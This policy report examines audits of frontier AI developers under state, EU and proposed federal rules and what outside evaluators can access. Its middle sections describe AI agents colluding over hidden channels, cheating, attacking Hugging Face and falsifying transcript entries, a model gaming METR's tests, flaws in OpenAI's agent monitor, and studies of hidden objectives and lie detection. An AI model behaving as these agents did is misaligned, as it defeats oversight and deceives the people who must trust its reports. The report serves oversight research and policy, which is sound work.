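The European Commission's powers are broader in some ways, although it isn't obliged to use them. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model. It can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient to judge whether the provider complies. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms across the EU. It can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, and can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.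 A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, compared with the Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

National regulators must meet a stricter test to obtain the source code of a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool. Article 74(13) of the Act requires a reasoned request and sets two further conditions. The code must be necessary for assessing whether the system conforms to the Act's requirements, and the regulator must already have exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. A regulator investigating whether a hiring tool discriminates against women would therefore start with the documentation, the training data and tests of the tool. It could ask for the code only if those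 did not settle the question.

This order of steps protects trade secrets, and it probably hinders the regulator less than it seems to. Much of what a modern AI system does depends on its training data and the numbers it learned from that data, so reading the code may not reveal why it rejects certain applicants. Delay is the more serious risk, because a provider could supply documents slowly and argue at each stage that the regulator hasn't yet exhausted the alternatives. Nobody will know how much this matters until the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

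### Who sees the full report

In Illinois, an auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the law, but the developer can redact the report before anyone in government reads it. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The engrossed text supports that reading, since it requires the developer to send a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and to give them access to the report on request, but only "with redactions."

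The bill exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" those two offices from freedom-of-information requests, but the exemption doesn't oblige a developer to give the state anything. The drafters evidently thought the offices might obtain a full report. A developer might hand one over voluntarily, for example, or the attorney general might get one through a lawsuit. But the attorney general would need some reason to sue, and the most useful evidence might be under the redactions.

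Suppose an auditor finds that a developer skipped its biological-weapons test before releasing a model. The developer might redact the finding and claim that publishing it would endanger public safety. If that isn't true, the redaction is unlawful, because Illinois allows only redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. But only the developer and the auditor know what was redacted. The developer may have bound the auditor to confidentiality, and the law's whistleblower protections appear to cover only the developer's own staff. The next year's auditor would be entitled to the unredacted version and could object, but the developer could redact that objection too.

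A. 11636 would close most of this gap. State officials could inspect the unredacted report on request. The verifier, who would have seen the redacted text and have no reason to hide it, would also have to say whether the redactions in the developer's framework and other published safety documents were lawful.

The New York bill would also make the verifier compare the developer's statements about catastrophic risk with the audit's findings. If a chief executive told a legislative committee that the company runs every test in its framework, and the verifier found that it had skipped two, the verifier would have to report the inconsistency. The verifier would judge only whether the statement was true, and the attorney general could later consider whether the executive was lying. The bill covers statements to the public as well as to officials. For a large company, that could mean thousands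 of interviews and social media posts, so in practice a verifier would have to concentrate on the important ones.

Illinois's audit may cover some of the same matters, because it tests compliance with the law's whole section on frameworks, which includes the rules on redactions and the ban on false statements. An auditor who read the audit requirement literally would have to check both. However, the law's list of what the report must contain includes neither, so an auditor could easily overlook them.

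The FRONTIER Act has different disclosure rules for its two kinds of audit, compliance audits and IVO assessments. One clause would give federal officials only a redacted version of the compliance audit. Another would require a developer that redacts a publication to send the full text to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the scheme. Together, the clauses probably entitle the Under Secretary, but not the US attorney general, to the full audit report, and the sponsors should say so explicitly. The rules for IVO assessments are clearer. The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. If an official thought the public version hid too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule on the redactions.

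Under California's recommendations, licensed auditors would have sufficient access to models and would give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' summary, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

### Following a framework and having a good one

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework without judging whether the framework is adequate. For example, an auditor checking compliance with xAI's 50% limit on lying would check the model's score and whether the limit applied to that model, but not whether a model that lies 49% of the time is safe to release. Judging that would take an adequacy review, which neither the Illinois law nor the New York bill requires.

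The Illinois and New York provisions both go slightly beyond a checklist. The Illinois auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority. The auditor could report that the head of safety had no power to delay a launch, even if the framework never promised that power. The New York verifier would identify parts of the framework that are too unclear to audit. But a company can carefully follow a clear framework whose thresholds are much too high.

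A compliance audit can make frameworks worse, because vague promises are easier to keep. If a developer has promised forty specific tests, a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less once audits begin. Anthropic's thinner framework for California suggests that developers face this pressure even without audits.

### The FRONTIER Act's adequacy test

The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework. The bill defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This definition would cover a company that had raised billions of dollars but sold little, which Illinois's higher revenue threshold would miss. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an IVO to judge whether their safeguards were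 adequate.

To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit a plan describing its tests and measurements, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of it adequate. The IVO would then report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that response was good enough. If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

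The bill also gives IVOs a reason to report problems. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. However, the bill would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. This might persuade cautious firms to enter a new and risky business, but the main penalty for careless work would then be losing the government licence.

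The standard itself is harder to defend. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $10 billion, and the only catastrophe it could cause would cost $1 trillion. Its safeguards are adequate if the probability of that catastrophe is below 1%. A developer that puts the probability at 0.5% and an IVO that puts it at 2% would reach opposite conclusions from the same tests, and nobody has a reliable way to show which is right.

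The formula also lets larger benefits justify larger risks. If the same model were expected to bring benefits worth $100 billion, it could pass with a 9% chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Developers would therefore gain from optimistic forecasts of their products' value. Much of the benefit would go to the developer and its customers, while many of the people exposed to the risk would get little of it. The Under Secretary's regulations could impose a stricter test for particular dangers, but the definition doesn't require one.

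Four of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors had earlier supported a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, under which licensed IVOs would also have audited large developers. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A rival proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced models itself instead of using private auditors.

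The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on AI developers. Its sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. For the largest developers, the Act would replace a compliance audit that the state may never see in full with a federal assessment of adequacy. The gain would be smaller for developers below the $5 billion tier, which would face a compliance audit either way. The federal audit would test only the developer's framework, whereas Illinois's also covers the rest of the section. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive reports and could sue over violations.

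### Whether auditors should judge adequacy

The best reason for adequacy standards is that the public cares about whether a model is safe, while a compliance audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework. Many readers will not notice the difference, so a headline saying that a developer "passed its safety audit" would reassure them even if the framework's thresholds were far too high. Adequacy standards would also remove the advantage of promising less, because a thin framework would count against the developer.

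California's experts similarly recommended that the state, "not companies themselves," set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the summary in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). EU law already does this in part. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission can object to weak safeguards even if a provider has kept all its promises.

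The main argument against adequacy standards is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks. If two competent auditors could examine the same model and disagree about whether it was safe, the result would depend on which of them the developer had hired. An official standard could also fall behind the technology, as Dean Ball argues of statutory ones. There may also be too few qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage even for Illinois's compliance audits, because financial auditors often lack AI expertise and AI researchers often lack auditing experience. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that a proper evaluation may need specialists in fields ranging from cybersecurity to mental health.

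There is also a political objection to letting private auditors decide how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit. Those decisions affect other people's lives, and voters can't remove a private auditor. A government that licenses auditors could also pressure them to be harsh with a company it disliked or lenient with one it favoured.

These are good reasons not to let an auditor's opinion on adequacy decide by itself whether a company may release a model, but much weaker reasons to prevent the auditor from giving that opinion. An auditor who thinks a threshold is too high can explain why, say how uncertain they are, and let regulators and other experts challenge the judgement. The FRONTIER Act mostly works this way, despite its awkward wording. It would penalise a developer for refusing access or failing to respond to the IVO's recommendations, but not simply for rejecting them.

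A public baseline like the one California's experts propose would make the auditor's job easier. If the state required specific tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, an auditor could check whether the developer had run them without having to decide how much testing was enough. The people who write the baseline would make that hard judgement instead. They would answer to the public more directly than a private auditor does, but if they set the baseline too low, auditors could truthfully report that a dangerous model had met it.

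## What outside evaluators have been allowed to see

Until Illinois's mandatory audits begin in 2028, outside evaluators in the United States depend on AI developers to give them access. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has carried out at least a dozen evaluations in partnership with developers since March 2023, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR's reports are useful here because they usually separate the claims it checked from those it accepted without checking.

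### Access to the model, information and time

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to study it. Evaluators can have plenty of one and almost none of another.

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read what comes back, sometimes including the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds partial access to the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, or the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access includes all the internal workings. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a model whose developer keeps it private.

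Outside evaluators can receive anything from yes-or-no answers about a company's internal tests to the full reports and transcripts. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information about the model into three Access Levels, from black-box access with minimal information (AL1) to white-box access with comprehensive information (AL3). They think developers could already offer the middle level. The levels describe what an evaluator receives, while Brundage and colleagues' four-step scale grades how much confidence an audit can give. More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for less of another. For example, some backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, are very hard to find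 by prompting, even for someone who has seen all the training data.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents must break into software through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, looked for ways to cheat, and eventually attacked Hugging Face.

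*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms of the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, could address only seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms all of this, but adds details that make some of the terms look better and others worse.

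The team consisted of two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice. It told them that its own researchers couldn't query the main model either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack. The only exception to the right to redact was that the team could always describe the general scope and terms of its work. Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

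The agreed scope covered only June 26 to July 13, a period set by OpenAI. The team could not investigate the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. It also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It could therefore explain what the agents did, but not why OpenAI had ended up with agents that would do it. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

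Within that scope, the researchers tested whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. On the first visit they received about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning) and a copy of the agents' main message board. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, and nobody knew how much the search had missed. On the second visit the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board, picked out the 15 about Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agents for only three of the 15 messages. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

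OpenAI had earlier said that collecting a broader dataset would take substantial extra time. For the third visit it provided 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for the board's address. This time the researchers traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, though they couldn't find the exact action for six of those. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

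This is a good test of completeness, because the agents had not written their messages to support OpenAI's account. But the copy of the board also came from OpenAI. The agents had used other channels too, and METR did not carefully check OpenAI's estimate that the board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the same software. METR also relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though it noticed no sign of redaction.

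There is strong evidence that about 1,200 agents used the board, about 700 joined the attack, and many of them wrote that it was outside their task. The evidence about their motives is weaker. An AI model classified the motives in 100 transcripts from the period when agents were joining fastest. In 97 of them, the agent appeared to want information about the program that would score it, but the researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

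The team's conclusions about concealment are the least certain. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the false entries the team found were small, obvious experiments. Larger deceptions might have left no trace, although METR would have expected to find some of intermediate size if agents had attempted them.

The researchers also depended heavily on OpenAI's technology. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the researchers could not have covered so much material in six days without using GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free credits for this work. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been copies of Sol. METR found that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's deceptive code submission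 was malicious. METR saw no evidence that Sol had lied but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI's redactions mostly affected what the public could see. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that the report disclosed any other removal important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR about that, but METR had at least seen the missing material.

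### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5

When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its August 2025 release, it could measure the model's test performance but also had to consider whether the model was doing its best. It asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

The public cannot read that checklist. Sato commented that METR's redactions from its GPT-5 report included the checklist's details and exact wording, and that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions. But in November 2025, METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances about a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says in that report that its GPT-5 assessment had also relied on OpenAI's assertions about the model's expected abilities, the pressures in its training, how to get the best performance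 from it, and what it could access. The questions about GPT-5 may have been different, but the later summary shows the kind of information METR needed.

| What OpenAI said about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | What could follow if it were false |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities | METR tested a weakened model |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Its written reasoning could look innocent when its aims were not |
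| OpenAI had shared any tool or technique known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI's staff could get far more out of the model than METR did |
| No known evidence directly contradicted METR's core results | OpenAI's own tests might show greater abilities |
| The model had no critical safety role, and a human oversaw any security-critical work | The model might have had a chance to sabotage safeguards or evidence |

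METR did not independently verify any of these statements. It assumed they were true.

In METR's own tests, the later model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours and 42 minutes, up from two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR projected that OpenAI's models would reach at most about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. It judged that even 20 hours would be too little for models to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive and spread outside anyone's control, the two dangers it was studying. Both the measurement and the projection could have been too low if the model had been hiding its abilities or if OpenAI had a much better way of running it.

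METR could check some of OpenAI's assurances. It tried two other ways of running the model, and both worked less well than its own. It also read the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance. But that is reassuring only if training had not taught the model to disguise its reasoning, as OpenAI had also assured METR. METR admitted that its evidence against deliberate deception was weak.

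OpenAI could also truthfully say there was "no known evidence" if it had never run certain tests, or if the person answering hadn't heard about some results. METR would have needed OpenAI's internal test reports to find out. Charnock and colleagues place yes-or-no assurances at the lowest level of information about internal testing, and full reports and transcripts at the highest. Brundage and colleagues would expect even the least demanding audit on their scale to include staff interviews and records of the company's decisions.

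The assurances were still worth requesting, for the same reasons that financial auditors ask managers for signed letters. A company's refusal to give one can also be a sign of a problem.

By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR more access than before. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version of the model without the usual restrictions, its raw chain of thought, updated answers to a questionnaire, and information about internal incidents. But the model cheated on METR's tests so often that the main measurement became useless. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but that conclusion depended partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

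OpenAI also had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it did not change any conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It also thought that no traditional pre-release evaluation could tell a safer model from one that had learned to avoid detection, because this requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

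### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has often examined Anthropic's written arguments that its models are safe. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work or safeguards. Anthropic shared the redacted and unredacted drafts, then supplied more evidence in writing and in conversation. METR judged the redactions justified on balance. This judgment helps readers, who could not otherwise know whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

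Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed in March 2026, again with an unredacted copy. METR published separate reviews of two versions of the report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) lists some of the evidence METR saw, including five passages missing from the public version of the argument, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The internal review may have been especially valuable, because employees writing for colleagues have less reason to sound reassuring. METR also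 tried to mark which of its conclusions drew on non-public evidence, so readers could see where they had to take METR's word.

These reviews go further than checking whether a company followed its own framework, because METR also judged whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusions. But a reviewer working from documents and answers can find a bad inference more easily than a missing fact, such as a worrying experiment the company never mentioned. Two dozen answers give a company more chances to contradict itself, but each is still the company's own statement, so METR's agreement with a conclusion is only as reliable as the facts Anthropic supplied.

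METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The reviews are dated October 20 and November 5, just after Anthropic began letting some METR researchers examine the company much more closely.

### Evaluators inside the company

Several developers have experimented with giving outside evaluators closer access. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risks from their internal use of AI. METR had more direct access to non-public information than in earlier evaluations and more independence in what it wrote, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

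The break-in at Hugging Face strengthened the case for going further. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that testing the final version of a model just before release could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the facts support it. OpenAI told METR that the main model in the attack was a research model not intended for release, so testing only before releases would never have covered it.

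METR and Redwood tried a closer arrangement at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, a period that overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation. Each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they used company devices that stayed in the building.

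The two researchers could check for themselves whether OpenAI's monitoring worked, and they found several ways around it. OpenAI later said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had also agreed not to reveal on their own what OpenAI had redacted from that summary, so readers knew less about the gaps than they did with the Hugging Face report.

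Anthropic went further on October 15 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). It gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly comparable to those its own risk assessment teams use (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). It also encouraged employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Both UA.News and Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) describe the access as employee-level.

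Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications, but it can still require METR to remove information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may then describe what kind of material it removed and say whether it thought the removal was justified. The exception for architecture could matter, because a model's design can affect whether its written reasoning is a reliable guide to what it is doing. If those details were removed, METR could still tell readers that an important part of the argument was missing.

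METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has created two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.

Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to stationing government inspectors in large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against the company, because banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience behind them. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right that they can't review everything, but they can choose what to examine without telling the company in advance.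 This makes it riskier to leave a bad result out of a report, as long as METR has enough time to follow up on what it finds.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators with employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. The accord is loose enough that the agreements could satisfy it without meeting Altman's promise. Employee-level access matters because an evaluator who has it may discover a problem that nobody thought to include in the assignment.

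### Why developers limit access

Goyal and colleagues attribute developers' reluctance mainly to trade secrets and privacy. The concern about trade secrets is real even when evaluators are honest. Someone with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it produces. An evaluator who works with several developers could also unintentionally carry useful ideas from one to another. METR, for example, now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

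Having evaluators work on site with company devices can keep documents inside the building, and a confidentiality agreement can let a developer punish a deliberate leak, but evaluators will still remember what they learned. A developer could ask for a team whose members agree not to review its rivals for a year or two. That would help, though it would be expensive while qualified evaluators are so scarce. The Hugging Face investigation also suggests that developers can often protect secrets by controlling publication. OpenAI let three outsiders study about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, then restricted how much of that reasoning they could quote.

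User privacy is a good reason to keep evaluators away from customers' conversations, which may include medical questions or business plans. Evaluators can check many safety claims without them, because the relevant evidence is in the developer's own test logs. But an evaluator who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice in practice needs evidence from real use. The developer could remove identifying details before sharing conversations, or run the evaluator's analysis itself and share only the totals, although the evaluator would then have to trust that the developer had run the analysis correctly. Charnock and colleagues point to technical methods that could let an evaluator analyse data without seeing it, but think these need to become more efficient and easier to use before anyone can rely on them at scale.

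Developers also worry that someone could copy the model. White-box access might help an attacker reconstruct parts of it, possibly including its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting evaluators study it through a controlled interface. The risk of copying is a much weaker reason to refuse black-box access. As Goyal and colleagues note, anyone who can query a model can use its answers to train an imitation. Developers accept that risk with paying customers, and a few vetted evaluators add little to it.

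Security is a stronger objection when evaluators need a version of the model without safeguards. A malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak instructions for getting past the safeguards on the public version. Charnock and colleagues recommend measures that other industries already use, including background checks, temporary accounts, access only to what each person needs, and logs of everything evaluators do. A small team is also easier to supervise but can examine less, so a developer that limits the team for security reasons should expect to give it more time.

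Access also takes up employees' time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms so the two sides don't have to renegotiate everything. OpenAI's experience in August shows that the burden can be manageable. It had turned down METR's first request for a broader set of data because of the time involved, but less than two weeks later it produced most of what METR needed, while still investigating the attack.

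## What technical tests can and cannot confirm

Access helps evaluators only if they have a test that can settle the claim they are checking, and some developer claims are much easier to test than others. The table lists five kinds of claim, roughly from easiest to hardest to test.

| Kind of claim | Example | Technical check | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which model is in use | "The public model is the one we tested" | Compare digital fingerprints of the two | Versions the developer hasn't mentioned |
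| Model behaviour | "It refuses to help with weapons" | Run tests on it | Behaviour the tests don't bring out |
| Computing use | "Training took fewer than 10^26 operations" | Compare the claim with records from the chips | Chips the verifier doesn't know about |
| Training history | "We never trained it to hide its reasoning" | Repeat parts of the training from saved records | Training missing from the records |
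| Internal decisions | "The safety team could have stopped the launch" | None | Everything, so the verifier needs documents and interviews |

### How much access, data and computing an auditor needs

Goyal and colleagues tested how much access, data and computing each help an auditor. Access ranged from the model's final answer alone, through the raw score behind that answer, to the hidden layers, which hold the intermediate calculations between input and output. Data was the number of queries or transcripts the auditor had. Computing was the size of the auditor's "probe", a small neural network that learns to turn what the auditor can see into a finding. The researchers trained probes at every combination of the three and scored them on cases the probes had not seen. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and few queries, an auditor can trade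 one resource for the other.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model recommends 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. In symbols, Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, where f(x) is the model's yes-or-no prediction for person x and A is the person's group. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave the probes between 4 and 100 answers at a time. For all but the smallest probes, more answers reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03.

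Internal access matters little here because the auditor can measure the gap between the two groups' rates from the model's outputs. If the auditor queries the model about 50 people in each group and compares the rates, the standard error is up to 0.10. With 5,000 people in each group, it falls to about 0.01. This supports the EU's rule that a regulator should exhaust other tests before demanding a hiring tool's source code.

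Goyal and colleagues tested whether probes could detect manipulated answers. For example, an auditor might ask how a model would treat one job applicant, and the developer might return the model's answer for another. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, choosing substitute answers that reversed the original but had similar confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

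Probes that saw only the final answer scored about 0.50, regardless of probe size or number of queries. A bare "yes" does not show which applicant it belongs to. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the layer nearest the input added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. With this extra access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely helped.

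Those gains raise the average to only about 0.69, but that average includes probes with very few queries. The simulated developer handed over real internal data from the wrong applicant. A developer that invented the data might be harder to catch, though it would have to make many numbers consistent instead of one.

The researchers tested lie detection on four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model then gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. Probes given only the text of the reply scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly more than the 0.90 scored by probes given 3,000 transcripts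 and no hidden layers. Probes given 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The researchers then tested the same probes on kinds of lies the probes had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knows something after a user reveals a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on two of the models the score for one kind of lie was close to chance. More training data often lowered these scores, and more access sometimes did too. The probes may have partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie rather than lying itself. An auditor who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate how well the probes detect lies.

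The results from the first two tasks are weak evidence about chatbots. Each small classifier took five inputs and, going by its layer sizes, had 865 adjustable parameters. The researchers also knew the right answers and trained their probes on more than a thousand similar classifiers, which an auditor examining one secret model would not have. Some of the paper's charts show only the best of 64 runs, which overstates how well an auditor could expect a probe to work. However, a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

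The broad pattern is still believable because it follows from where the evidence is located. A law that set one level of access for every audit would give some auditors more access than they need and others too little to do their job.

### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then challenged four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues attribute the difference to access to the model's weights and training data, since the team that could only query the model failed. The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it comes from one model and one unsuccessful team, which may have been less skilled or less lucky. It also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more.

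Human teams can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced them with AI agents. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Winning depended heavily on both searching the training data and using interpretability tools, which help an investigator read a model's internal activity. Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game, so they might do worse on another model.

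Sheshadri and colleagues used a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An AI agent investigated each model and had up to ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse. Even on the easiest models, they raised the average only from 40.2% to 46.9%.

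This seems to contradict the 2025 game, but none of these tools let the agent search the training data. The best "black-box" tools also needed more than a chat window, because they had the model continue raw text, and a developer would have to permit that. An evaluator bargaining for access might therefore gain more from training data and flexible querying than from the weights alone. Human experts might make better use of the weights than the agent did. In one case a tool pointed to programming-test formats, which were relevant to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

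An audit's success rate also determines how much a clean result lowers the chance that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose that chance is 10% before the audit, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds hidden objectives 58% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it finds them 22% of the time, the average success rate on the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. Real hidden objectives may be harder to find than ones researchers have deliberately planted, so a clean result could lower the chance by even less.

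### Why a passed test may not support a declaration

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) separates three questions about a test: whether it measures the right property, whether its setting resembles real use, and what conclusions its results allow. Suppose a developer gives a model a multiple-choice biology exam and then declares that the model can't help anyone make a weapon. The exam may measure recall instead of the ability to give practical help. Its setting also differs from real use, where a person could ask follow-up questions, search the internet and try again. Even on a good exam, a low score wouldn't prove that the model could never do better.

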